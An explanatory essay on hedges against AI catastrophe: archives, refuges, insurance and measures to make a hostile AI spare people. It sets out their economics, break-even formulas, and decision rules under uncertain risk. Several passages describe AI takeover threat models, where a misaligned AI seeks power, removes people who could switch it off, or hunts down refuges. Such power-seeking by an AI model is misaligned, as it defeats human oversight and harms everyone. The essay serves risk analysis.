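# Hedging against catastrophic loss from advanced AI

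## What a hedge is and which AI catastrophes it could cover

A hedge against AI catastrophe is a measure taken in advance to reduce the world's losses if advanced artificial intelligence goes badly wrong. Proposals include insurance policies, stocked shelters, archives of technical knowledge, messages for whoever might live on Earth after humanity, arrangements that would give a hostile AI system some reason to leave people alive, and the preservation of brains for later revival. Most AI safety work tries to prevent the catastrophe, while hedging prepares for the possibility that this work fails.

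A printed archive is about the simplest example of a hedge. Suppose a foundation prints the essentials of farming, medicine, metallurgy and electrical engineering on durable paper, adds what researchers have learned about making AI systems safe, and puts a full set in a dry vault in each of eight countries. The archive doesn't change what AI companies do or the chance that one of their systems causes a disaster. It can only change the aftermath. If the disaster wrecks industry and leaves scattered survivors, those within reach of a vault may skip some generations of rediscovery. If nobody survives, the archive is useless. If an AI system ends up running the planet, the archive gives people no advantage over it, because the system already has the same knowledge and can destroy the vaults.

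### Smaller losses and smaller chances

The distinction between reducing a loss and reducing its probability comes from economics. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished three responses to a hazard. With market insurance, the policyholder pays a premium in good times and receives a payout in bad ones. Self-insurance is any action that makes the loss smaller, and self-protection is any action that makes it less likely. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, applied these categories to health. They class early detection of a serious illness as self-insurance, because it reduces the damage the illness does, and diet and exercise as self-protection. They concede that some measures do both.

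In the simplest model, a person has income I in a good year and I − L in a bad year, which occurs with probability p. Self-insurance lowers L and self-protection lowers p. Market insurance moves income from the good year to the bad one without changing L or p.

The expected loss is p × L, so halving either number halves it, but a risk-averse person prefers to halve the loss. If there is a 10% chance of losing 100, cutting the loss to 50 and cutting the chance to 5% both reduce the expected loss from 10 to 5, but only the smaller loss makes the bad outcome less severe. Ehrlich and Yin find that, for someone averse to risk, the last dollar spent on self-protection (lowering the chance) has to reduce expected loss by more than the last dollar spent on self-insurance (lowering the loss). That counts in favour of hedging, but only if some measure can make the loss smaller, and finding one is most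 of the difficulty for the worst AI outcomes.

A hedge, such as self-insurance, reduces the loss if a catastrophe happens without making the catastrophe less likely. Prevention, such as self-protection, makes the catastrophe less likely. Market insurance is a hedge for the policyholder, but for humanity as a whole it only shifts the loss from one party to another.

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) starts from the observation that a country usually cannot buy insurance against war or disaster and has to rely on the other two instruments. It gives the example of an island that floods every other year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with fifteen-foot dikes. The island can also hedge by stockpiling food, and higher dikes make this easier because they leave more dry years in which to save. To have a given amount ready for the flood year,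 the island must set aside a fifth of that amount in each dry year with six-foot dikes, but only a tenth with fifteen-foot dikes.

A government that runs the two programmes separately will miss this saving, and Ihori and McGuire show that it may also give up on prevention. If the island can cover itself fully at a fair price and treats that price as fixed, it is as well off in wet years as in dry ones, so it sees no gain in fewer floods and stops building dikes. They call this self-inflicted moral hazard, where moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk because one is covered against the loss. No hedge against AI catastrophe offers close to full cover, so the extreme version does not carry over. A milder one might, if a government or a company worried less about the odds of catastrophe because it had bunkers and archives.

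### The case of the refuge

Whether a measure counts as a hedge or as prevention can depend on how "the catastrophe" is defined. A refuge is a place stocked and isolated so that a group of people can live through a global catastrophe. It does nothing to stop a pandemic or a war, but it makes either one less likely to kill everyone, so it seems like prevention if the catastrophe is human extinction.

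Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to settle this. The three Oxford researchers describe three layers of defence that a danger must break through before it can end the species. Prevention reduces the likelihood that a catastrophe strikes at all. Response reduces the likelihood that a catastrophe, once under way, grows into a severe global one. Resilience reduces the likelihood that a severe global catastrophe ends in human extinction. Each layer has its own probability of failing, and the probability of extinction is their product:

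p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g the chance that such a catastrophe goes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. With invented figures of 20%, 50% and 10%, their product p is 1%. A refuge that halves e lowers p to 0.5% without changing c or g.

Whether a refuge counts as a hedge depends on which event we call the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is the disaster that starts the damage, a refuge is a hedge, because it leaves c unchanged and probably reduces the loss that follows. That is the sensible definition for AI, where the question is what people can still save after prevention has failed. Someone who uses "catastrophe" only for extinction would call the same refuge prevention, but that is only a difference in terminology.

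Because halving any one of the formula's three factors halves p, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor a given budget could halve the most times. A probability already close to 100% is usually a poor target. In their example, a large asteroid does global damage almost as soon as it hits, so g is close to 1 and the money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food. If the budget is large enough, they expect all three layers to deserve a share, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

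Outcomes other than extinction can also leave nothing to rebuild. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint that traces routes from AI failures to permanent harm, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people stay alive and even prosperous. The term total loss covers the worst of this range, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of nearly everything valuable that humanity's future could have held. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that whether a comfortable but powerless humanity 
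falls under it is as much a moral judgement as a factual one.

Their accounting follows the same logic as the three layers. They multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that one of the permanent endpoints follows, and treat recovery measures as ways to lower the second probability. They then add a separate term for permanent losses that occur without a catastrophe, for instance if people hand decisions to machines over decades until they can't reverse the process. A vault or shelter built for disasters would not prevent such losses. They also note that the odds of recovery can get worse while the total risk falls, because if prevention mostly stops the milder catastrophes, the ones that remain will be harder to recover from.

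### Misaligned AI, takeover and the published odds

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. In training, a program adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the system's outputs score well. A system can score well and still pursue goals its developers did not intend, and researchers call such a system misaligned. It might seek power without being malicious or conscious, because more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action are useful for a wide range of goals, and people who might switch it off stand in the way. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this argument does not imply that every capable AI must seek power, and that much depends on the system and the constraints around it.

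An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI systems hold effectively all power, whether or not people survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a lethal example, in which an AI agent kills humans to prevent them from interfering with its objectives. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without taking over. A terrorist group might use an obedient system to help design a virus, or competing states might hand decisions to automated systems that escalate a war. These routes matter for hedging because they can end with no AI in charge.

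Nobody can measure how likely these catastrophes are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the following hundred years at about one in ten. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain of six premises to estimate a risk of roughly 5% by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different group was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the survey answers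 are probably accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

All of these figures predate current AI systems, and wide disagreement is normal in this field. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a 2015 assessment with estimates from 0.00003% to 5% for various scenarios that could end in irreversible collapse. The review *Extinction of the human species* finds that extinction from natural threats, for which the data are better, is extremely unlikely, and that there is far more uncertainty about human-made threats. Sienicki and Sienicki give no number.

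Ord, Carlsmith and the survey also don't estimate the chance of an AI-caused collapse that people survive, the outcome in which shelters and libraries would be most useful. Ord and Carlsmith focus on AI that escapes human control, and the survey combines extinction and disempowerment in one question.

### Three cases

A survivable collapse is a catastrophe that destroys industrial civilisation but leaves some people alive and no AI in control. A large war or an engineered pandemic that kills most people could cause one. There is a fairly good case that some people would survive, since populations are scattered and some depend little on modern infrastructure. It is much less clear whether the survivors would ever rebuild. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an open and important question, and add that a civilisation that never recovers, or recovers in a weaker form, might fall to a later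 danger it could once have easily averted. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one leaves knowledge and the capacity to rebuild intact. Storing books, seeds and tools is an attempt to preserve both.

In extinction without a lasting AI, all humans die and no AI system keeps running afterwards. A pandemic might kill everyone, or an AI system might do so and then stop because nobody was left to staff the power stations and chip factories it depended on. Any hedge against this outcome has to benefit someone other than us. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction as the end of humanity's prospects, but note that an assessment would have to classify it differently if successors could carry on those prospects. The case for leaving messages to a later civilisation depends on that second view.

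AI takeover differs from the other two cases because an opponent remains afterwards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for dangers in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everybody, and they warn that such an actor can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. Unlike a virus, an AI system in control of satellites, records and factories could search for bunkers, and keep searching for as long as it had a reason to.

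The table sets the main kinds of hedge against the three cases.

| Hedge | Survivable collapse | Extinction without a lasting AI | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial insurance | Weak: the insurers and courts behind the policy collapse too | None: no one is alive to collect | None: a policy gives no claim on an AI that holds all power |
| Refuges | Strong: a group with food and shelter can outlast the worst period | None: extinction means that every refuge has failed | Weak: the AI can search for the occupants |
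| Archives of knowledge | Strong: survivors can read what they would otherwise have to rediscover | Slight: a later species would first have to decipher them | None: the AI has the knowledge and can remove the copies |
| Messages to later civilisations | Slight: survivors need working manuals more than warnings | Possible: a later civilisation could learn what ended this one | Weak: the AI may erase them or prevent any successor from arising |
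| Measures that make a misaligned AI likelier to spare people | None: no AI is in control | None: the deaths have happened and no AI remains to act differently | Possible: they bear on what the AI chooses to do |
| Brain preservation | Weak: cold storage needs upkeep that a collapse interrupts | Very slight: revival would need a capable and willing successor | Uncertain: the AI decides whether to keep or revive anyone |

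Brain preservation fits the table poorly because the main argument for it concerns the time before any catastrophe. If people who die during that time have some chance of revival, they lose less from slower, more careful AI development.

The entry for refuges under AI takeover is the most open to dispute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that late-stage measures could raise resilience against hostile actors, and they cite a proposal for isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with a permanent crew. Such a refuge might well hold out against a human group bent on killing everyone, or against an AI system with limited reach. A completed takeover would be harder to survive, because the refuge would have to stay hidden or unimportant for as long as the AI lasted, and its occupants would have no obvious time to come out. The evidence on safe locations does not help much here. The regional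 study *No Place to Hide?* compared places by their resilience to nuclear war, asteroids and comets, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and pandemics. It found that no place was resilient to all of them and that Australia was resilient to the widest range. Much of Australia's advantage comes from its distance and home-grown food, which would not hide people there from an AI that controlled the world's satellites.

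## How to estimate what a hedge is worth

A hedge costs money whether or not a catastrophe happens. It yields a return only if the catastrophe happens, the hedge survives, somebody uses it, and using it helps. Multiplying rough guesses for each step gives a first idea of whether the price is reasonable.

### The formula and the break-even probability

For a printed archive in eight vaults, the calculation starts with p, the probability of a survivable collapse in which the archive could help. Ord's estimate of one in ten is the wrong number for p because it covers existential catastrophes from unaligned AI.

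The next term, s, is the chance that the archive survives. Extra copies help a great deal if the vaults fail independently. If each of the eight has a 30% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 94%. A common-cause failure, the loss of several backups to one event, removes most of that advantage. If a single war would destroy either all eight vaults or none, the chance that at least one survives falls to 30%.

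The third factor, u, is the chance that someone uses the archive, given that it survived. People have to know it exists, reach it, read its language and have enough food to spend time studying it. The fourth, a, is the share of the loss that this use averts. It is usually the least certain number, because it depends on how the survivors would have fared without the archive. L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of building and maintaining the hedge, both in the same units.

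expected benefit = p × s × u × a × L

net value = p × s × u × a × L − C

The break-even probability is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the hedge is worth its cost. It is the value of p that makes the net value zero:

p* = C ÷ (s × u × a × L)

All the numbers in this example are invented. The archive costs $200 million. It has a 50% chance of surviving a collapse, survivors have a 20% chance of using it if it does, and its use averts 1% of the loss. Multiplied together, these factors mean that the archive averts an average of 0.1% of the loss in a collapse. If the loss is $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output, the archive saves an average of $100 billion per collapse. It therefore breaks even if the probability of a collapse is $200 million divided by $100 billion, or 0.2%. The archive is worth buying for someone who puts that probability at 1%, which makes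 the expected benefit $1 billion, but not for someone who puts it at 0.1%, which makes the expected benefit $100 million.

The break-even probability is very sensitive to the guesses. If survivors have a 2% chance, rather than 20%, of using a surviving archive, it rises tenfold to 2%. If all three fractions are a third of what the buyer supposed, it rises 27-fold to 5.4%. A break-even probability above 100% means the hedge isn't worth buying even for someone certain of the catastrophe.

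Multiplying an average s by an average a overstates the benefit, because the two factors are not independent. A collapse mild enough to spare the vaults is also likely to leave engineers, libraries and working machines, so the archive would add little. The archive could add a lot after the worst collapses, but it is less likely to survive them. A more careful estimate would divide collapses into a few degrees of severity, calculate the product for each and add up the results.

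### Hedging compared with prevention

The same $200 million could go to prevention. Call the share of the loss that a hedge saves h, which is s × u × a. The expected loss without any measures is p × L. The hedge lowers it by p × h × L, while prevention that cuts the probability by d lowers it by d × L. The two are worth the same when

d = p × h

If the risk is 10%, a hedge that saves 0.1% of the loss is worth as much as prevention that cuts the risk from 10% to 9.99%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk, using the same invented loss of $100 trillion.

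| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected benefit of a hedge that saves 0.1% of the loss | Cut in the probability that is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $200 million | 0.0002 percentage points |
| 1% | $1 billion | 0.001 percentage points |
| 10% | $10 billion | 0.01 percentage points |
| 50% | $50 billion | 0.05 percentage points |

The hedge is worth more as the risk rises because it pays out only if the catastrophe happens. A prevention project that takes a fixed 0.01 points off the risk is worth $10 billion in every row. The hedge is worth less than that project at a risk of 1%, the same at 10% and five times as much at 50%.

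This advantage disappears if prevention removes a fixed fraction of the risk. A project that cuts any risk by a thousandth of its size is worth as much as the hedge in every row, since both scale with p. It is unclear which assumption fits AI better. But people who put the risk very high often do so because they doubt that anyone knows how to control advanced AI, and that doubt also lowers the fraction they can expect prevention to remove. Hedging therefore looks better to them both because the risk is high and because prevention would remove less of it.

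The equation also gives the amount of moral hazard that would cancel a hedge's benefit. If an archive that saves 0.1% of the loss made companies or governments careless enough to raise the risk from 10% to 10.01%, the extra risk would cancel the whole benefit. No one could detect a change that small. For a hedge with a small h, the effect on other people's behaviour may matter more than whether the vaults survive.

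Hedging and prevention also make each other less valuable. Shulman and Thornley give an example with engineered pathogens in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that such a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size ends in an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever is added second would reduce it by only 0.25. The effect is unequal when the hedge is weak. Prevention that halves the risk also halves the value of the archive, while an archive that saves 0.1% of the loss makes prevention only 0.1% less valuable.

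### Which catastrophes remain

So far the loss has been a single sum of money. If the concern is total loss, the accounting of Sienicki and Sienicki is more useful. As a formula, it is

p(endpoint) = p(cat) × (1 − Q) + p(endpoint without the catastrophe)

where p(cat) is the probability of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and Q is the chance, once it has happened, of avoiding extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent loss of human influence. A refuge or an archive raises Q, and the risk it removes is p(cat) times the increase in Q.

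Q is a demanding standard because people have to escape all three endpoints. A refuge that brought its occupants through a catastrophe but left them permanently under an AI's control would still count as a failure. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying separate estimates of the chance of escaping each endpoint, since the endpoints can share causes.

Invented numbers can illustrate their warning that Q can fall while the total risk also falls. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, made up of an 8% chance of a mild one and a 2% chance of a severe one. Suppose also that people avoid a permanent endpoint after 90% of mild catastrophes and 20% of severe ones. Q is then 76%, and the risk of a permanent endpoint through catastrophe is 2.4%. Now suppose better security prevents three-quarters of the mild catastrophes and none of the severe ones. The chance of a catastrophe drops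 to 4%, split evenly between mild and severe. Q falls to 55%, but the risk of a permanent endpoint through catastrophe also falls, to 1.8%.

Anyone who judged the new security by Q alone would conclude that it had done harm. The new security also affects which hedges to choose. An archive that works only after mild catastrophes would lose three-quarters of its value, because p in its formula has dropped from 8% to 2%, while a deep refuge built for severe ones would keep all of its value. As prevention improves, hedges against severe catastrophes become relatively more attractive, though they are also harder to build.

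Sienicki and Sienicki add that prevention and recovery may draw on the same institutions, staff and infrastructure. If one emergency agency runs both, a single disaster could disable both, and recovery plans may rely on the networks they are supposed to replace.

### How much spending the loss could justify

US agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare a loss of life with a cost in dollars. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation used this as its main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

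Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a total risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% in the next decade if the risk is constant. They assess a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, laboratory security, arms control and research on AI safety. They project that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

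With a world population under 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves an expected 181,500 or so American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Because the benefit may come only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. This is well above the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If they also use their main value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio exceeds 20.

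The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate of how much the package reduces the risk. To defend the 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine all the ways the world might turn out, given what we know, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is a judgement that no one has confirmed by measurement. There is some room for error, though, because even with their cautious values for everything else, the package would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points.

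The economist Charles Jones treats AI separately. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best division, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers:

- the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%
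- the risk itself
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption

Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for the first, 1% for the second and 180 for the third, the last because a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. Their product is 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of GDP would make sense even with these cautious values.

His full model has a 1% risk that materialises after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result gives no weight to future generations, and counting one the size of the present population raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

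Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP (more than $310 billion a year in the US) in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. It was zero when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, a fivefold drop in the effectiveness of spending cuts the optimal amount from 15.8% of GDP to zero. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right amount but that it is far larger than present spending.

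Both analyses are about prevention, so neither total would be a sensible budget for refuges and archives. In Jones's model, spending is useful only because it lowers the chance that a person alive now will die in an extinction. A refuge for a few thousand people might save the species, but it would barely change that chance, so a purely selfish citizen would pay almost nothing for it.

Using the value of a statistical life leads to the same conclusion. If a refuge for 1,000 people kept everyone inside alive through a catastrophe that would otherwise have killed them, the lives saved would be worth $11.8 billion. Multiplying that by the 1.85% risk for the decade gives about $218 million before discounting. This may pay for a modest shelter, but it is tiny compared with the sums for prevention, which could protect everyone.

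The larger benefit of a refuge would go to people not yet born, if its occupants rebuilt. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods", meaning they do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They want governments to base funding for refuges on what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. They don't want governments to give overwhelming weight to future generations, since most voters would reject the sacrifices this could demand. An average of $5 a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year, which they consider enough to build extensive refuges.

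The $5 is an illustration. As evidence that people could come to care, Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But people who give these answers may not be willing to pay for a bunker.

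Their figures for prevention still provide a benchmark for hedges. If $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, then at the same rate $200 million cuts it by 0.00005 points. Against a 1% risk of collapse, a $200 million archive would be as cost-effective as the package if it saved one part in 20,000 of the loss. With the more optimistic cut of 0.5 points, it would have to save one part in 4,000. Both thresholds are low, but they come from the average of a very broad package, and the best prevention projects should do much better than that average.

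### Several catastrophes at once

A government that worries about AI must also consider pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government can't assess large projects against these dangers one by one, even with reliable figures for each.

In one example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless someone averts them, and each would halve consumption at that date. If only one of them existed, society would give up 33% of its consumption, both now and at the later date, to avert it. With the second in the background, society would give up 40% to avert the first, because a further loss hurts people more when they are already going to be poor. It would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because the first sacrifice makes the second more painful.

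Now suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worthwhile on its own, because 35% is less than 40%. But once society has paid for one, the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption and still costs 35%, so the best policy is to avert exactly one. Martin and Pindyck also describe a case with three catastrophes in which society should avert the two lesser ones and leave the one with the best ratio of benefit to cost.

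These results apply when projects are large compared with the economy, or when there are very many small ones. Spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety is large, so Jones's figure can't simply be combined with similar figures for pandemics and war. Jones notes that other dangers would affect his answer, but he expects little change if those dangers are small. A $200 million archive costs too little to displace other spending.

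One hedge may work against several dangers. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at around 3% over the next hundred years. If the chance of an AI-caused collapse were 1% over the same period, and an archive worked equally well after either, the right p would be close to 4%. Judging the archive by the AI risk alone would understate its value by about three-quarters. A measure that depends on an AI deciding to spare people would not help after a nuclear war.

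### What surviving once is worth

In Martin and Pindyck's example, a second danger raises the value of dealing with the first because people survive both but end up poorer. A second danger that could kill everyone lowers that value instead, because surviving this century is worth less if humanity will probably die out in the next one.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against very high estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. He uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r) ÷ r. The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

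An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone is worth f × v, whatever the value of r. When r is higher, the action is more likely to save the world, but the saved world lasts for less time on average, and the two effects cancel exactly. An action that instead removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when r is higher. Taking one point off this century's risk is worth half a century when r is 2% and a twentieth of a century when r is 20%.

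If each century is more valuable than the last, the estimate rises, but not by enough to save the pessimist's argument. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 times as much if value grows with the square of time.

Thorstad thinks the assumption that could restore an enormous value is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. If risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. That value falls to 3 centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts 50.

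Thorstad doubts that this drop in risk will come. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support such a large drop. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but pessimists think most of the risk comes from human technology. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, richer societies spend more and more on safety until the risk approaches zero. He objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists think it comes from technology, and that the model assumes societies spend the optimal amount on safety, which they currently don't.

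He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, and critics have focused on that omission. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply posted on an online forum, distinguishes risks that recur for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroid strikes, from risks that come with a single transition. Superintelligent AI may belong to the second group. If humanity survives its arrival, that danger may not return, and a benign system might suppress other risks.

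The reply also objects to using one fixed rate when nobody knows the rate. A risk of 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review on climate change, leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at most a tenth of that. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the rate is 0.01%.

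The reply puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. At 5%, if securing survival means a risk of 0.01% per century from then on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about ten centuries, a hundred times its value in Thorstad's basic model. When a commenter asked why the figure shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the same cut would be worth about one century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* has since extended the model to risks that vary over time and to effects that last for different lengths of time.

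Thorstad's argument applies more strongly to hedges than to prevention. Preventing a catastrophe saves billions of people who are alive now, which is a benefit even if humanity dies out a few centuries later. A refuge saves few of them, so its value depends almost entirely on how long the survivors' descendants would last and how well they would live.

The reply about AI as a single transition also supports the case for refuges and archives less than the case for prevention. A society that develops advanced AI safely has passed the transition, but if survivors of a collapse recover, they or their descendants face a second development of advanced AI and its risk.

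## Judging a hedge when the probabilities are unknown

Every formula for a hedge's value needs a probability of catastrophe, and experts do not agree on one for AI. A fire insurer knows the odds because it has records of many thousands of houses, so two actuaries who look at the same street will set similar premiums. AI is a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts disagree about the model itself, meaning which causes matter and what they lead to. One researcher may expect trained systems to seize power, while another may expect them to stay obedient and worry that governments will use them to fight a war. Different hedges work against these two dangers.

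Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the theory, and AI catastrophes raise two of them: imprecise probabilities and unbounded value.

### Three rules and three different answers

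Suppose a foundation can afford one of three hedges, each costing $1 billion, and consults two experts. The first puts the chance of a survivable collapse at 5% and of an AI takeover at 0.5%. The second puts them at 1% and 2.5%. All the figures are invented, and the table's amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Hedge | Saves in a collapse | Saves in a takeover | Expected saving if the collapse expert is right | Expected saving if the takeover expert is right | Average | Largest regret |
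|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 60 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 100 |
| Refuge | 40 | 30 | 2.15 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 70 |
| Measures that make an AI likelier to spare people | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 60 |

A foundation that gives the experts equal weight and maximises expected value buys the archive. If it gives the takeover expert more than about 57% of the weight, the sparing measures have the highest expected value instead. The refuge doesn't have the highest expected value under any weighting.

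Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. The regret of a choice in a given scenario is the difference between what it saves and what the best available hedge would have saved. If the foundation buys the archive and a takeover follows, for example, it misses a saving of $100 billion. Under this rule, the foundation chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, here the sparing measures.

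That makes the rule usable when nobody trusts the probability estimates, but it also leads to some strange choices. The foundation would buy the same hedge if both experts put the chance of a takeover at one in a billion. Its choice can also change when someone adds an option that the rule rejects. Suppose a second, better archive at the same price would save $90 billion in a collapse. Its largest regret is still 100, so the foundation doesn't buy it. But the largest regret of the sparing measures rises from 60 to 90, and the foundation now buys the refuge.

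In robust decision-making, analysts run each option through many models, look for one that does acceptably in nearly all of them, and then search for the conditions under which it would fail. If "acceptably" means saving more than the hedge costs, only the refuge meets that standard on both experts' odds. This result depends on the estimate that the refuge would save $30 billion in a takeover. If the true figure is below $24 billion, the refuge costs more than it saves on the takeover expert's odds, and there are good reasons to doubt that a refuge would survive a takeover at all.

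The foundation might do better by splitting its money between an archive and sparing measures. If half the budget buys half the benefit, the split saves $30 billion in a collapse and $50 billion in a takeover. The expected saving is $1.75 billion using the collapse expert's probabilities and $1.55 billion using the takeover expert's, and the largest regret falls to $50 billion. The split is therefore more robust than the refuge and has a smaller maximum regret than the sparing measures alone. Its average expected saving is $150 million lower than that of the archive alone.

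### The dismal theorem

The table assumes that analysts can put a finite number on each loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman used the example of global warming to argue that they can't do this for some catastrophes. He argued that the worst and least likely outcomes then determine the entire result of the calculation.

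In Weitzman's model, future consumption varies around a known average, but nobody knows how widely. People must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which contain few disasters or none. Allowing for every spread that fits the data produces a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which the probability of extreme losses shrinks slowly as the losses get bigger. An extra unit of consumption is also worth more to people who have less left. Its value rises exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the disaster's probability falls only as a power of that scale, so the product of the two grows without limit.

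To keep the answer finite, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption. The floor depends on λ, the rate at which society would give up consumption to lower the probability of its own destruction. With ordinary risk aversion, a λ of 100 implies a floor at about 1% of present consumption, and a λ of 1,000 a floor at about 0.1%. If M is the consumption people would give up today for one more unit in the future, its expected value E[M] grows without bound as λ does:

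E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞

A modeller can always remove the infinity in Weitzman's dismal theorem by capping the damage, but the recommended spending then depends on the cap, and nobody knows where to set it. Weitzman doesn't claim that anyone should spend an infinite sum, and he later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form (Weitzman 2011).

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and extended the reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He objected that a utility function like Weitzman's makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a one in 10²⁰ chance of impact, but real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous.

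Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. In his simplified version, the theorem requires risk aversion to exceed one plus the tail's exponent, which is smaller for fatter tails. He collected ten-year changes in output per person for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the cases, and his estimates of the exponent ran from about 2.4 for the worst declines to 4.5. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, but Weitzman's illustrative value is 2. These data are decent evidence about national slumps but much weaker evidence about AI, because every country in them could still trade with a world that had not collapsed. Nordhaus does list "robotic enslavement" among the extreme events that deserve attention.

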